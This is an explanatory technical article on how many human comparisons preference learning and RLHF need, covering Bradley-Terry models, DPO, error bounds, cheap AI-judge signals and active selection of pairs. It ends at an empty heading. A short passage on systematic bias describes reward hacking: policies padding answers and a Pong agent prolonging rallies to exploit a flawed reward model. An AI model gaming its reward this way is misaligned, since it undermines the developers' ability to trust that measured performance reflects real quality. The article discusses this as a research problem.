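# How many human comparisons preference learning needs, and when cheap signals reduce the number

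## Learning from comparisons, and what counts as a cheap signal

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their choices between options. A typical system shows a person two answers to the same question, or two short clips of a robot moving, and records which one the person prefers. From many such records it learns to predict further choices, and often it trains a second program to produce things that people would choose. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use it because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or polite answer.

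Learning from comparisons takes human time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes an early demonstration in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots, using people's comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. Contractors took three to five seconds per judgement, and each game used about 5,500 judgements. At the US minimum wage, the roughly five hours of labour for one game cost about $36, more than the $25 spent on computing. Each judgement costs more when people compare two long answers about tax law, because the comparison takes minutes and requires a better-paid judge.

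A comparison is one judgement of which of two options is better. A human label is a comparison made by the people whose preferences we want to learn. We treat human labels as the truth, even though people contradict one another and themselves. A cheap label is a comparison or score from a cheaper source that may disagree with those people.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

Comparing two items can produce less noisy data than scoring each from 0 to 100, even though a score seems to carry more information. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The tasks included judging the areas of circles, guessing ages from photographs and rating search results. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers to either score or compare. They then converted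 the scores into comparisons by checking which item scored higher, and counted errors, or disagreements in the two tasks without a right answer. Direct comparisons were less noisy in six of the seven tasks. The error rate was 6% for comparisons and 17% for scores when judging circles, and 40% and 42% when finding spelling mistakes. Scores were slightly less noisy for advertising tag-lines. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks, often by nearly half.

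Experts also agree more when they compare items than when they rate them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings using both methods, with five experts assigned to each category of painting. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

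Comparisons don't record how much better the winner is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe one model that fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt and another that improves the style of answers to two prompts. Counting wins favours the second model. They prove that no method that uses only wins and losses can always pick the model its developer would prefer. They propose asking labellers how much they would pay for the better answer, which labellers reported added roughly 6–10% to the time per item. Plain comparisons are still the standard form of data, and most of the theory assumes them.

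### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to numbers, a learner needs an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a hidden number, its reward r, and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The right-hand side applies the logistic function, written σ below, to the reward gap. With a gap of 0, each option wins 50% of the time. With a gap of 1, the better option wins about 73% of the time, from 1 / (1 + 0.37), and with a gap of 2 it wins 88% of the time.

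The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Two answers with rewards 3 and 2 produce the same choices as two answers with rewards 103 and 102, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level. The curve also flattens at the top. Gaps of 5 and 10 both mean that nearly everyone agrees, and no realistic number of comparisons will distinguish them. Whitfill and Slocum criticize the model on this point, because correcting a typo and correcting lethal medical advice may both win almost every time.

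In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give one set of conditions that leads to the formula. Every response has a fixed reward, each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total, and the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution. Real annotators don't fit these conditions exactly. They differ in values and expertise, and they sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an answer was random.

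### From comparisons to a trained model

A reward model is a function, fitted to comparisons, that gives any response a score. For language it is usually a language model whose last layer has been swapped for one that outputs a single number. For each recorded comparison, training computes the loss

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

and adjusts the model to lower the average. If the model puts the preferred response ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31; if it puts that response behind by 1, the loss is 1.31. Where the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, this amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two sets of features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The features come from the language model itself and can number in the thousands (4,096 for one common model of modest size).

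Reward-model training relies mostly on those features, because a given response usually appears in a single comparison and the model must score new responses by their resemblance to old ones. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots' answers. It had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, enough to estimate a score for each chatbot directly.

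The next step trains a policy, which is the rule (such as a language model) that produces responses to prompts. Training raises the policy's average reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point π₀:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and KL is a standard measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The objective includes this penalty because the reward model is reliable only on responses like those people compared.

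Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, merges the two steps. For any reward function, the penalised objective has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Turned around, the equation expresses the reward through the policy:

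r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. The remaining terms can be substituted into the loss above, and training then adjusts the policy directly, without a separate reward model. If β = 0.5, a policy that makes the preferred response 2.7 times as likely as it was at the start, and the rejected one 2.7 times less likely, implies a reward gap of 1 and a 73% chance that the preferred response is chosen. DPO is simpler to run, but it does not necessarily reduce the number of comparisons needed. Liu and colleagues judge that a separate reward model can be better when labels are scarce.

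### How many labels are enough, and for what

The sample complexity of a learning task is the number of examples a method needs to bring its error below a chosen level with a chosen probability, such as below 5% with 95% probability. The examples here are human labels. The number needed depends on how error is defined, and work on preference learning uses at least three definitions.

Learning accurate reward parameters is usually the most demanding goal. The learned weights must be close to the true ones, so that a response predicted to win 73% of comparisons does win about 73%, and reward gaps on different prompts are comparable.

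Ranking new pairs correctly takes fewer comparisons than estimating their rewards accurately. The usual measure of ranking is accuracy, the share of unseen pairs that the reward model puts in the right order, and distorting the rewards doesn't change it as long as their order is preserved. For example, if two responses have true rewards 1 apart, the model orders them correctly whenever each estimate is off by less than 0.5. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) applies the same argument to picking the best K items from a list: the selection is correct if the gap between the true scores of the Kth item and the next one exceeds twice the largest estimation error. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) proves that accepting h wrong items in the selection further reduces the number of comparisons needed, by a factor proportional to h.

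An accurate reward estimate does not guarantee a good policy. A policy's error is the difference in true reward between what it produces and the best it could have produced. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that the estimated reward can converge on the true reward over the pairs people compared, while the policy that always picks the top-scoring response stays a fixed distance from the best, at any number of comparisons. A response that almost never appeared in those pairs can get a high score by luck, and the policy will pick it. Lowering the scores of poorly represented responses fixes this, provided the data have adequate coverage, meaning that the compared options represent well enough those the learner must later judge or produce.

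*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly. This happens when it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce, which makes the training gradient almost zero. A less accurate model that scores those responses further apart can produce a better policy in the same training time. A cheap signal that reduces the number of labels needed for accurate ranking may therefore save fewer labels, or none, when the goal is a good policy.

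### Where cheap signals come from

The most common source of cheap signals today is an AI judge, a language model that compares or scores responses in place of a person. In Constitutional AI, an influential version, the model also critiques and revises its own answers using a list of written principles. Liu and colleagues describe the use of an AI judge as replacing the human probability of preferring one response with the AI's, so the results depend on how closely the two match.

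Less expert raters are an older substitute, such as crowd workers in place of specialists or trainees in place of their seniors. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) uses a student doctor as its running example.

Hand-written rewards cost almost nothing per use. A programmer might reward a simulated robot for staying upright, or run a piece of generated code against a set of tests. Such checks can be very reliable for mathematics and programming, but they cover a narrow part of quality and don't measure tone or helpfulness. Even a sensible formula can work less well than people's judgement. Christiano and colleagues asked labellers to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, and these labels trained it better than a hand-written bonus for standing upright.

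Votes and other records of behaviour exist before anyone sets out to train a model. Zhao and colleagues mention a large collection of artworks whose scores come from online votes. Whoever collects such data has little control over who voted or what besides quality drew voters' attention.

Unlike these other signals, response times accompany a human label instead of replacing it. People decide quickly when their preference is strong and slowly when the options are close, a finding from psychology that *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses. The standard account, which *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also adopts, is the drift-diffusion model. In this model, an internal tally starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward gap, with random noise, and the person chooses when it reaches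 an upper or lower boundary. The average choice divided by the average time is then proportional to the reward gap, even when people choose the better option nearly 100% of the time and the choices alone barely reflect the gap's size. For linear rewards, *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) derives a much lower estimation error from choices and times together than from choices alone. This gain depends on the recorded time reflecting the decision, but with long texts people spend much of that time reading.

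### Systematic bias and random noise

All these sources make mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters more than the rate. For example, if people prefer the longer answer in 80% of pairs, an AI judge that always picks the longer answer agrees with them 80% of the time. So does a judge that picks the answer people prefer, except in a random 20% of pairs, where it picks the other one. A simple agreement score does not distinguish the two judges.

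Suppose everyone prefers the shorter of two answers, and each judge compares the pair 100 times. The erratic judge picks the shorter answer about 80 times, so the majority verdict is almost certainly right. Its errors are random noise, which averages out as labels accumulate. The judge that favors length never picks the shorter answer, and wouldn't in a million comparisons. Its errors are systematic bias. They all favor the longer answer, so more labels only make the learner more confident in the wrong choice.

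Random label noise makes the estimated reward gap too small. If 73% of people prefer the shorter answer, randomly flipping one label in five lowers the recorded share to 64%, which gives a reward gap of 0.57 instead of 1 under the Bradley-Terry formula. The shorter answer still ranks higher, but the true gap can be recovered only if the flip rate is known, and even then the learner needs more labels than it would with clean data. More cheap labels cannot correct systematic bias. Zhu, de Souza and colleagues observe that unlimited data from a cheap source can at best reproduce that source's own ideal policy, so some human labels are necessary whenever that policy differs from the human ideal.

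Human raters are also biased, and are known to prefer longer answers. Such a bias does the most damage once a policy is trained on a reward that contains it. The policy then raises its measured reward without a matching rise in the true reward, for example by padding its answers. This is called reward hacking. In one of Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the reward model saw comparisons only from the start of training and captured only part of the game Pong. The resulting player avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Ordinary tests can miss the problem because a reward model may predict raters' choices well on old responses but fail on the unusual ones that the policy learns to produce.

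### The question in exact form

The main question about a cheap signal is how many human labels it saves at equal final quality. Suppose that a reward model trained on human labels alone, the labelled-only baseline, orders 70% of new pairs correctly after 4,000 labels and 75% after 10,000. With a cheap signal added, it reaches 75% after 4,000. The rise from 70% to 75% at the same number of labels shows that the signal helps, but the saving is 6,000 labels, and calculating it requires knowing how the baseline improves as labels are added. The 4,000 must include any human labels used to check or correct the cheap signal. The saving also holds only for the chosen target and under the assumptions that relate the signal's source to the people it stands in for.

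## Proofs of how many comparisons are needed without help

Most proofs about learning from human labels alone assume that n comparisons have already been collected and that the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. Choosing each pair based on earlier answers can reduce the number needed. The central result is that the error of the fitted reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

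### The maximum-likelihood bound

Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response:

r(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + θ_dφ_d(x, y).

The weights θ are unknown, so the learner picks the values that make the recorded choices most probable. This is called maximum likelihood, and for comparisons it is the same as minimising the usual reward-model loss.

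The bound concerns errors in reward gaps. For each compared pair, take the difference between the fitted gap and the true gap, square it, average over all the pairs, and take the square root. Leaving out a small stabilising term, this root-mean-square error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

C is a fixed number that the proof leaves unspecified, and γ depends on the range of the rewards.

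The proof bounds the error in the fitted weights by dividing the slope of the loss at the true weights by the curvature of the loss. With unlimited data, that slope would be zero. With n comparisons, it is an average of n random errors and has size about √(d/n). The curvature measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from the truth, and it is at least γ in the directions that the compared pairs cover. Because the fitted weights have a loss no higher than that of the true weights, they can't be farther from the truth than roughly √(d/n)/γ.

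Twice as many features therefore require about twice as many comparisons. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% requires relatively few more, because it adds only about 4 to d, which may be in the thousands.

### Information in one comparison

The constant γ comes from how much information a single comparison gives about the reward gap. If the better option wins with probability p, this information (the Fisher information) is p(1 − p). For an evenly matched pair, it is 0.25. At a reward gap of 5, the better option wins 99.3% of the time, and the information is about 0.0066, roughly 38 times less.

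Lopsided pairs give little information about the size of the gap between the two options because the Bradley-Terry curve is nearly flat at large gaps. Out of 1,000 comparisons, the better option wins about 993 at a gap of 5 and 998 at a gap of 6, whereas its wins rise from 500 to 731 as the gap goes from 0 to 1. Estimating one gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 comparisons if the pair is even and about 15,000 if the gap is 5.

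The bound uses the smallest value of p(1 − p) that its assumptions allow. If rewards lie between −R and R, the largest gap is 2R, and

γ = 1 / (2 + e^(2R) + e^(−2R)).

The printed lemma has R where its proof has 2R. The number of comparisons depends on 1/γ², so it grows roughly as e^(4R). With a largest gap of 5, the bound gives a count about 1,400 times higher than if every pair were evenly matched.

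That factor is too pessimistic, since an even pair is at most 38 times as informative as any other pair in the data. The proof treats every pair as if it were the most lopsided one. It also allows for a lot of randomness in each answer, although the answers to lopsided pairs hardly vary. A wide range of rewards mostly hurts a learner that has to estimate the size of the gaps. If only the order matters, a single answer at a gap of 5 is right 99.3% of the time.

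### An accurate fit with a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues prove that an accurate reward can still produce a bad policy. Their example has four responses and two features that matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

D is the best response. In the data, n − 1 comparisons are between A and B, and one is between B and C. A and B share the first feature, so only the comparison of B with C gives information about that feature's weight. C is better than B by 1, but B still wins 27% of the time. When B wins, the only evidence about the first feature is in its favour, so its fitted weight is positive. The policy then picks A or B and loses at least 1 compared with D.

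More data of the same kind doesn't help, because every additional comparison is between A and B. The expected loss stays above 0.1 for any n. The model still fits the data closely, since the wrong weight affects only one of the n comparisons. The example limits the weights to a size of 2, so the fitted weight is off by at most 3. With 10,000 comparisons, that contributes at most 0.03 to the root-mean-square error.

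The remedy is to choose the policy pessimistically. The learner keeps every weight vector within the bound's distance of the fitted one. It scores each policy by the lowest reward that any of these vectors would give it, relative to a reference response, and picks the policy with the highest score. If C is the reference, its score is 0. The true weights are very probably among those kept, in which case A cannot score above its true reward of −0.9. D's score depends only on the second weight, which n − 1 comparisons determine well, so it approaches 0.1 as n grows. With enough data, the chosen policy picks D.

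In general, the pessimistic policy falls short of the best one by at most the bound on the reward error times a coverage factor. This factor is small when the compared pairs represent the best policy's responses well. The pairs don't need to cover bad responses, which helps in practice because there are so many of them. The exact calculation is not feasible for a neural network, but Zhu and colleagues see the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy as a rough substitute.

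### The matching lower bound

Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the square-root law across all problems of this kind. Any learner's policy falls short on some problem by at least a constant times Λ√(d/n), where Λ is the limit on the coverage factor. The proof assumes a linear reward, more than six features, a fixed set of comparisons that covers every direction of the weights, and n at least a constant times dΛ².

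The hard problems consist of d/3 prompts with three responses each. On every prompt, two responses are nearly tied for best, and one of the two appears in few comparisons. The proof sets the difference between these two at about Λ√(d/n), just too small to detect reliably with n comparisons.

These problems therefore change with n, and the near-ties get closer as the dataset grows. A learner may do much better on one fixed problem. The rewards are also close to zero, where comparisons are most informative, and γ does not appear in the result. The lower bound confirms the dependence on d and n, but it does not establish whether a wide range of rewards necessarily requires exponentially more labels.

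### When errors fall much faster

If the reward gaps stay fixed, a learner that only has to find the best response soon stops making mistakes. Suppose two responses differ by 1 in reward, so that the better one wins 73% of comparisons. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the majority verdict is wrong with probability at most 0.5% after 50 comparisons and about 0.002% after 100. With a gap of 0.1, guaranteeing at most a 0.5% chance of error takes about 4,300 comparisons.

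Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a result of this type for linear rewards. For large enough n, the expected shortfall of their method is at most e^(−n/(CH)). The hardness H is the largest value, over all prompts and all responses that are not the best, of

(variance of the estimated gap to the best response) / (true gap)²,

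with the variance scaled to one comparison. When nobody compared two responses directly, the method adds up gaps from pairs that people did compare. The gap between A and C, for example, is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Where several combinations would work, the method uses the one with the least variance. If none exists, the same comparisons fit two different sets of weights, and Chen and Tan prove that every method must fail on at least one of them.

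They also prove that the exponent is the best possible up to a constant. But the guarantee requires a unique best response to each prompt, and the constant depends on the range of the rewards. H also depends on the smallest reward gap between the best response and the runner-up on any prompt. Most chatbot prompts have a vast number of almost equally good answers, so H would be enormous and the exponential decline would start very late. Picking the runner-up in a near-tie loses little reward, so the square-root law is probably the better guide for chatbots.

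Noise-free answers can also speed up learning. Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, study a learner that receives pairs of samples from an unknown distribution and is told which sample in each pair is more probable. If the answers are always correct, the estimation error after n pairs shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Ten times as much data then reduces the error by a factor of ten instead of about three.

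Suppose samples come from a bell curve with a known width and an unknown centre, and the preferred sample in each pair is always the one nearer the centre. Each answer then shows which side of the pair's midpoint the centre is on. After n pairs, the centre must lie between the closest midpoint on its left and the closest on its right, and the gap between them shrinks as 1/n. If the standard deviation is 1, this gap is about 0.00035 after 10,000 pairs, whereas averaging the 20,000 samples would leave a typical error of 0.007. Jourdan and colleagues prove a lower bound that also shrinks as 1/n.

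This gain comes from near-ties, where the midpoint of two samples is very close to the centre. The two samples are then almost equally good, and people choose between them nearly at random. With Bradley-Terry noise, Jourdan and colleagues find that preferences improve only the constant, and the error goes back to shrinking as 1/√n. Their fast rate also requires samples from the target distribution and preferences that depend on the unknown parameter. The exponential distribution does not meet the last condition, because the smaller sample is more probable whatever the parameter is. They do not claim that their estimator suits real language-model training.

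### Margin and connectivity

The bounds above cover only linear rewards or simple distributions, but most reward models are neural networks. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a bound for any bounded class of reward functions that includes the true one. The bound depends on the size of the class, the number of labels, margin and connectivity.

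The margin of a pair is the true reward gap between its two responses. Pairs with wide margins tolerate a rough fit.

Connectivity measures coverage. For any two candidate reward functions, we can divide their disagreement on the compared pairs by their disagreement on the test responses. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio across all candidates. If it is close to zero, the data can barely distinguish two reward functions that judge the test responses differently. In the example with four responses, connectivity is about 1/n because two reward functions that differ only in the first weight disagree on a single comparison.

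Put together, the share of test pairs that the fitted reward orders correctly is at least

(share of pairs with a margin of k or more) − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

for whichever k gives the highest value. D is a constant, and the complexity term is larger for more flexible classes and shrinks no faster than 1/√n. In this bound the squared error of the reward gaps also falls no faster than 1/√n, while in the linear bound it falls as 1/n. That is the price of covering neural networks.

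Pukdee and colleagues also measured both quantities on real data. For each of four public preference datasets, they trained a linear reward on 10,000 pairs, using fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. They then tested all four rewards on the same pairs from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, with labels from a separate reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
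|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The same number of labels gave accuracies eight points apart. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, while UltraFeedback contains general instructions, and this mismatch shows up as low connectivity. SHP did better than both despite smaller margins. But there are only four datasets, and they differ in other ways, such as label quality. PKU-SafeRLHF also gave slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. In a simulation that changed only which responses appeared in the pairs, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

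### When choices violate Bradley-Terry

Some preferences don't fit any set of scores. Suppose A beats B in 70% of comparisons, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. If people compare the three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three options the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, however many labels there are.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that, in general, the fit approaches the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, where pairs that people compared more often count for more. Two teams that ask the same people about different pairs can therefore end up with different rewards, even with unlimited labels.

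Their simulation separates this error from sampling error. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the data followed Bradley-Terry. When the data violated it, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, even though the fitted reward kept getting closer to the best available approximation.

Violations of the Bradley-Terry model can come from how developers build pairs. The model holds if the preferred and rejected responses to each prompt are drawn independently, one from a pool of winners and one from a pool of losers. Pukdee and colleagues warn that it may fit badly when someone writes the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

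### Best-of-N pairs

Developers often sample N responses to a prompt, pick the best, and pair it with either the worst or a random other response. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyse this practice, assuming that whoever picks the best response never makes a mistake.

A larger N widens the margins. Suppose one response is better than 90% of what the model produces and another is better than 60%. If the rejected response is a separate random draw, a Bradley-Terry fit learns a gap between the two of about (N − 1) × log(0.9/0.6). The gap is 0.4 at N = 2 and 6.1 at N = 16, while the order of the responses stays the same. But when N is large, the winners all come from the top of the range, so the data contain hardly any pairs of middling responses and connectivity falls, which can happen exponentially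 in N.

A large N should therefore help when there are few training pairs and matter less, or hurt, when there are many. In a simulation, N = 2 caught up with larger values at around 8,192 pairs and beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points at 131,072. With UltraFeedback prompts and a reward model as the judge, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2, and the smaller N never overtook the larger one.

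A fourfold cut in training pairs can still increase the number of human labels needed. Pukdee and colleagues count log₂N comparisons to find the best of N responses, or 4 for N = 16. That is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, but a tournament among 16 responses has 15 matches. The 2,048 pairs would therefore take 30,720 human comparisons, compared with 8,192 for ordinary pairs. A larger N saves labour if people can spot the best of 16 at a glance, as they sometimes can with images. For long texts, it probably adds more work than it saves.

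People can also rank all K responses to a prompt, and developers commonly split such a ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error of this method shrinks as √(d/n), where n is the number of rankings. The six pairs from a ranking of four therefore do not count as six independent labels. Fitting the ranking as a whole gives a lower variance than splitting it into pairs when n is large.

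### Fitting scores or differences

When numerical scores already exist, the developer can fit either the scores or the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods. It assumes that each score contains a part the model can learn and a part that depends only on the prompt, as when raters give every answer to a hard question a low score.

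Taking differences removes the part that depends on the prompt, which could otherwise distort the fit. But it discards the absolute level of the scores, which increases the variance when the sampled responses to a prompt rarely differ in the features that matter. For linear rewards, Lee and colleagues prove bounds in which neither approach is always better.

Their experiments show the same trade-off. In simulation, fitting the scores worked better when there were no prompt effects, but using differences worked better as those effects grew. In a test on language-model responses scored by three reward models, using differences worked better for all three once each of the 800 training prompts had at least 64 scored responses. At 512 responses per prompt, it reduced the shortfall in reward by 10% to 24%.

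Lee and colleagues also analyze the number of prompts separately from the number of responses per prompt. When the learner chooses from a finite list of reward functions, part of the error bound shrinks only as prompts are added. By that bound, 10,000 labels spread over many prompts can be more useful than 10,000 labels on a few. These results are for squared-error losses on numerical scores, and it is still unknown whether they hold for Bradley-Terry losses on choices.

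### From a bound to a count

For large n, Zhu and colleagues also derive the variance of the fitted weights, which avoids the unknown constant C. If all pairs are about equally lopsided, a root-mean-square error of ε in the reward gaps takes approximately

n = d / (p(1 − p) × ε²)

comparisons. Take 4,096 features and pairs in which the better response wins 73% of the time, so that the true gap is 1 and p(1 − p) is 0.197. An error of 0.5 then takes about 83,000 comparisons, and an error of 0.1 takes about 2.1 million. If the typical gap were 5, an error of 0.5 would take 2.5 million. For that last case the original bound, at 95% confidence, gives 370 million, still to be multiplied by C².

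Neural networks can learn from far fewer comparisons than the formula gives. In *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021) mention a network with 5.9 million parameters that learned from comparisons among 80 images and performed well on a test set. Eighty images form only 3,160 different pairs, while the formula gives 120 million comparisons when d is 5.9 million and the other numbers are as in the first case above.

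The number of parameters is a poor stand-in for d. Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually vary in far fewer directions than there are features. A pretrained network also starts with useful features, so the labels only have to determine how to weigh them. If the network only has to rank responses, large errors in the gaps between their scores can be acceptable.

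Proof techniques also make the bounds looser. Kadıoğlu and colleagues study N items that people compare in random pairs. The same item appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the proof has to account for this. They show that about dN log³N/ε² comparisons are enough if N is at least about d/ε². With the smallest permitted N, that count grows as d², rather than as d in the linear bound.

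The formulas are not a safe upper limit for neural networks either. When the reward is not linear in its parameters, Zhu and colleagues' bound contains a term that does not shrink as n grows, and they leave removing it as an open problem. A developer who wants the labelled-only baseline for a neural network therefore has to measure it by training on increasing numbers of human labels and recording the error each time.

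## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Active learning can reduce the number of human comparisons needed by choosing which pairs people compare. After each round of answers, the algorithm estimates which pairs would be most informative, sends those pairs to people and updates the reward model with their answers. This needs no second source of labels, but it takes extra computing, and people have to answer in rounds instead of all at once.

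### Four items and one open question

Suppose four responses, A, B, C and D, have true rewards of 3.25, 0.25, −0.25 and −3.25. Earlier answers have shown that A is the best and D the worst, so only the order of B and C is still unknown. If pairs are chosen at random from the six possible, an average of five questions in six will be about pairs whose order is already known, such as A and D, where A wins 99.8% of the time.

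Those five questions still provide some evidence about B and C, because B is probably better than C if A beats C more often than it beats B. But this indirect evidence is weak. One question about B and C adds 0.235 units of Fisher information about the gap between them, while one question about each of the other five pairs adds 0.035 in total. Six random questions therefore give about 0.27, and six questions about B and C give 1.41, roughly five times as much. B wins 62% of its comparisons with C, so by Hoeffding's inequality about 100 direct answers are enough to order the two with at most a 5% chance of error, while random selection would take roughly 500.

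Longer lists have a larger share of uninformative pairs. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, but only 99 of those are neighbours in the ranking. At the start, however, no pair's result can be predicted, so random selection wastes few comparisons.

### One selection rule, step by step

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a rule that Google DeepMind tested on a language model with nine billion parameters. Their reward model has 100 extra "heads", which are small networks that each turn the same features into a reward. The heads start from different random weights, so their predictions differ most where the data say little. Each round covers 64 prompts:

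1. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, which form 120 pairs.
2. For each pair, every head predicts the probability that the first response wins.
3. The program picks the pair whose 100 predictions have the highest variance.
4. A labeller compares the two responses.
5. Once all 64 answers are in, training updates the reward model, the heads and the policy.

An average prediction of 50% can come with high or low variance across the heads. If half the heads predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16, and an answer would be very informative. If all the heads predict 50%, the variance is zero. The learner is already confident that the two responses are about equally good, so another answer would add little.

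One of Asghari and colleagues' prompts asks whether a remark about water-rich foods is positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

### What theory guarantees

Random selection can fail badly when there are more prompts than questions. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) proves that, on some problems, a learner that picks prompts at random ends up with a policy that is worse than the best one by a fixed amount. The proof uses a prompt that random selection is likely to miss. With 1,000 prompts and 100 questions, for example, the chance of never asking about a given prompt is 90%. If there are more questions than prompts, the learner can ask about all of them.

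Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study a learner that must identify the better response in every pair in a fixed pool. For each pair, it keeps a confidence interval for the gap between the two responses' rewards. Many earlier rules ask about the pair with the widest interval, but even a wide interval can show which response is better. If the estimated gap is 3, give or take 2, the first response is almost certainly better. If it is 0.2, give or take 0.5, either response could be better. Zhao and Jun's rule subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error and asks about the pair with the highest result. In this example, it chooses the second pair, which scores 0.3, over the first, which scores −1.

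The paper compares the two approaches on d unrelated pairs, one with a small gap ε and the rest with a gap of 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the older approach takes d/ε² questions and the paper's approach takes d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 questions against 200. The older rule spreads its questions almost evenly in this example, so random selection would do about as badly. If all the gaps were equally small, the advantage would disappear, because every pair would need many answers.

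Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cover the harder case in which the learner must produce the options itself. A robot, for instance, has to carry out two movements before anyone can compare them. Their method combines randomised exploration with experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing informative measurements:

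1. The learner fits reward weights to the answers so far.
2. It draws random weights around that estimate, with a wider spread in directions that the data barely cover, and trains a policy for them. This makes it try behaviour that could turn out to be good.
3. It records a movement from this policy and one from a reference policy, without asking anyone to compare them.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the recorded pairs would increase its information by a fixed factor.
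5. From the recorded pairs, it picks the ones that most reduce the range of plausible weights. It stops when they are as informative as asking about every pair once, or when it has picked as many questions as there are pairs.

People can then answer the whole batch in parallel. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that the total shortfall in reward over T rounds grows roughly as √(κd³T), where κ is larger when the pairs can be more lopsided. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks as 1/√T, the same rate as without selection.

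The proof does not guarantee fewer questions. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite an earlier result that, in the worst case, the number of questions must grow in proportion to T to keep the total shortfall near √T. But in their experiment on balancing a pole on a simulated cart, the version with experimental design needed far fewer questions to reach the highest performance. They used the task's built-in reward to answer the questions.

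### Ranking a fixed list

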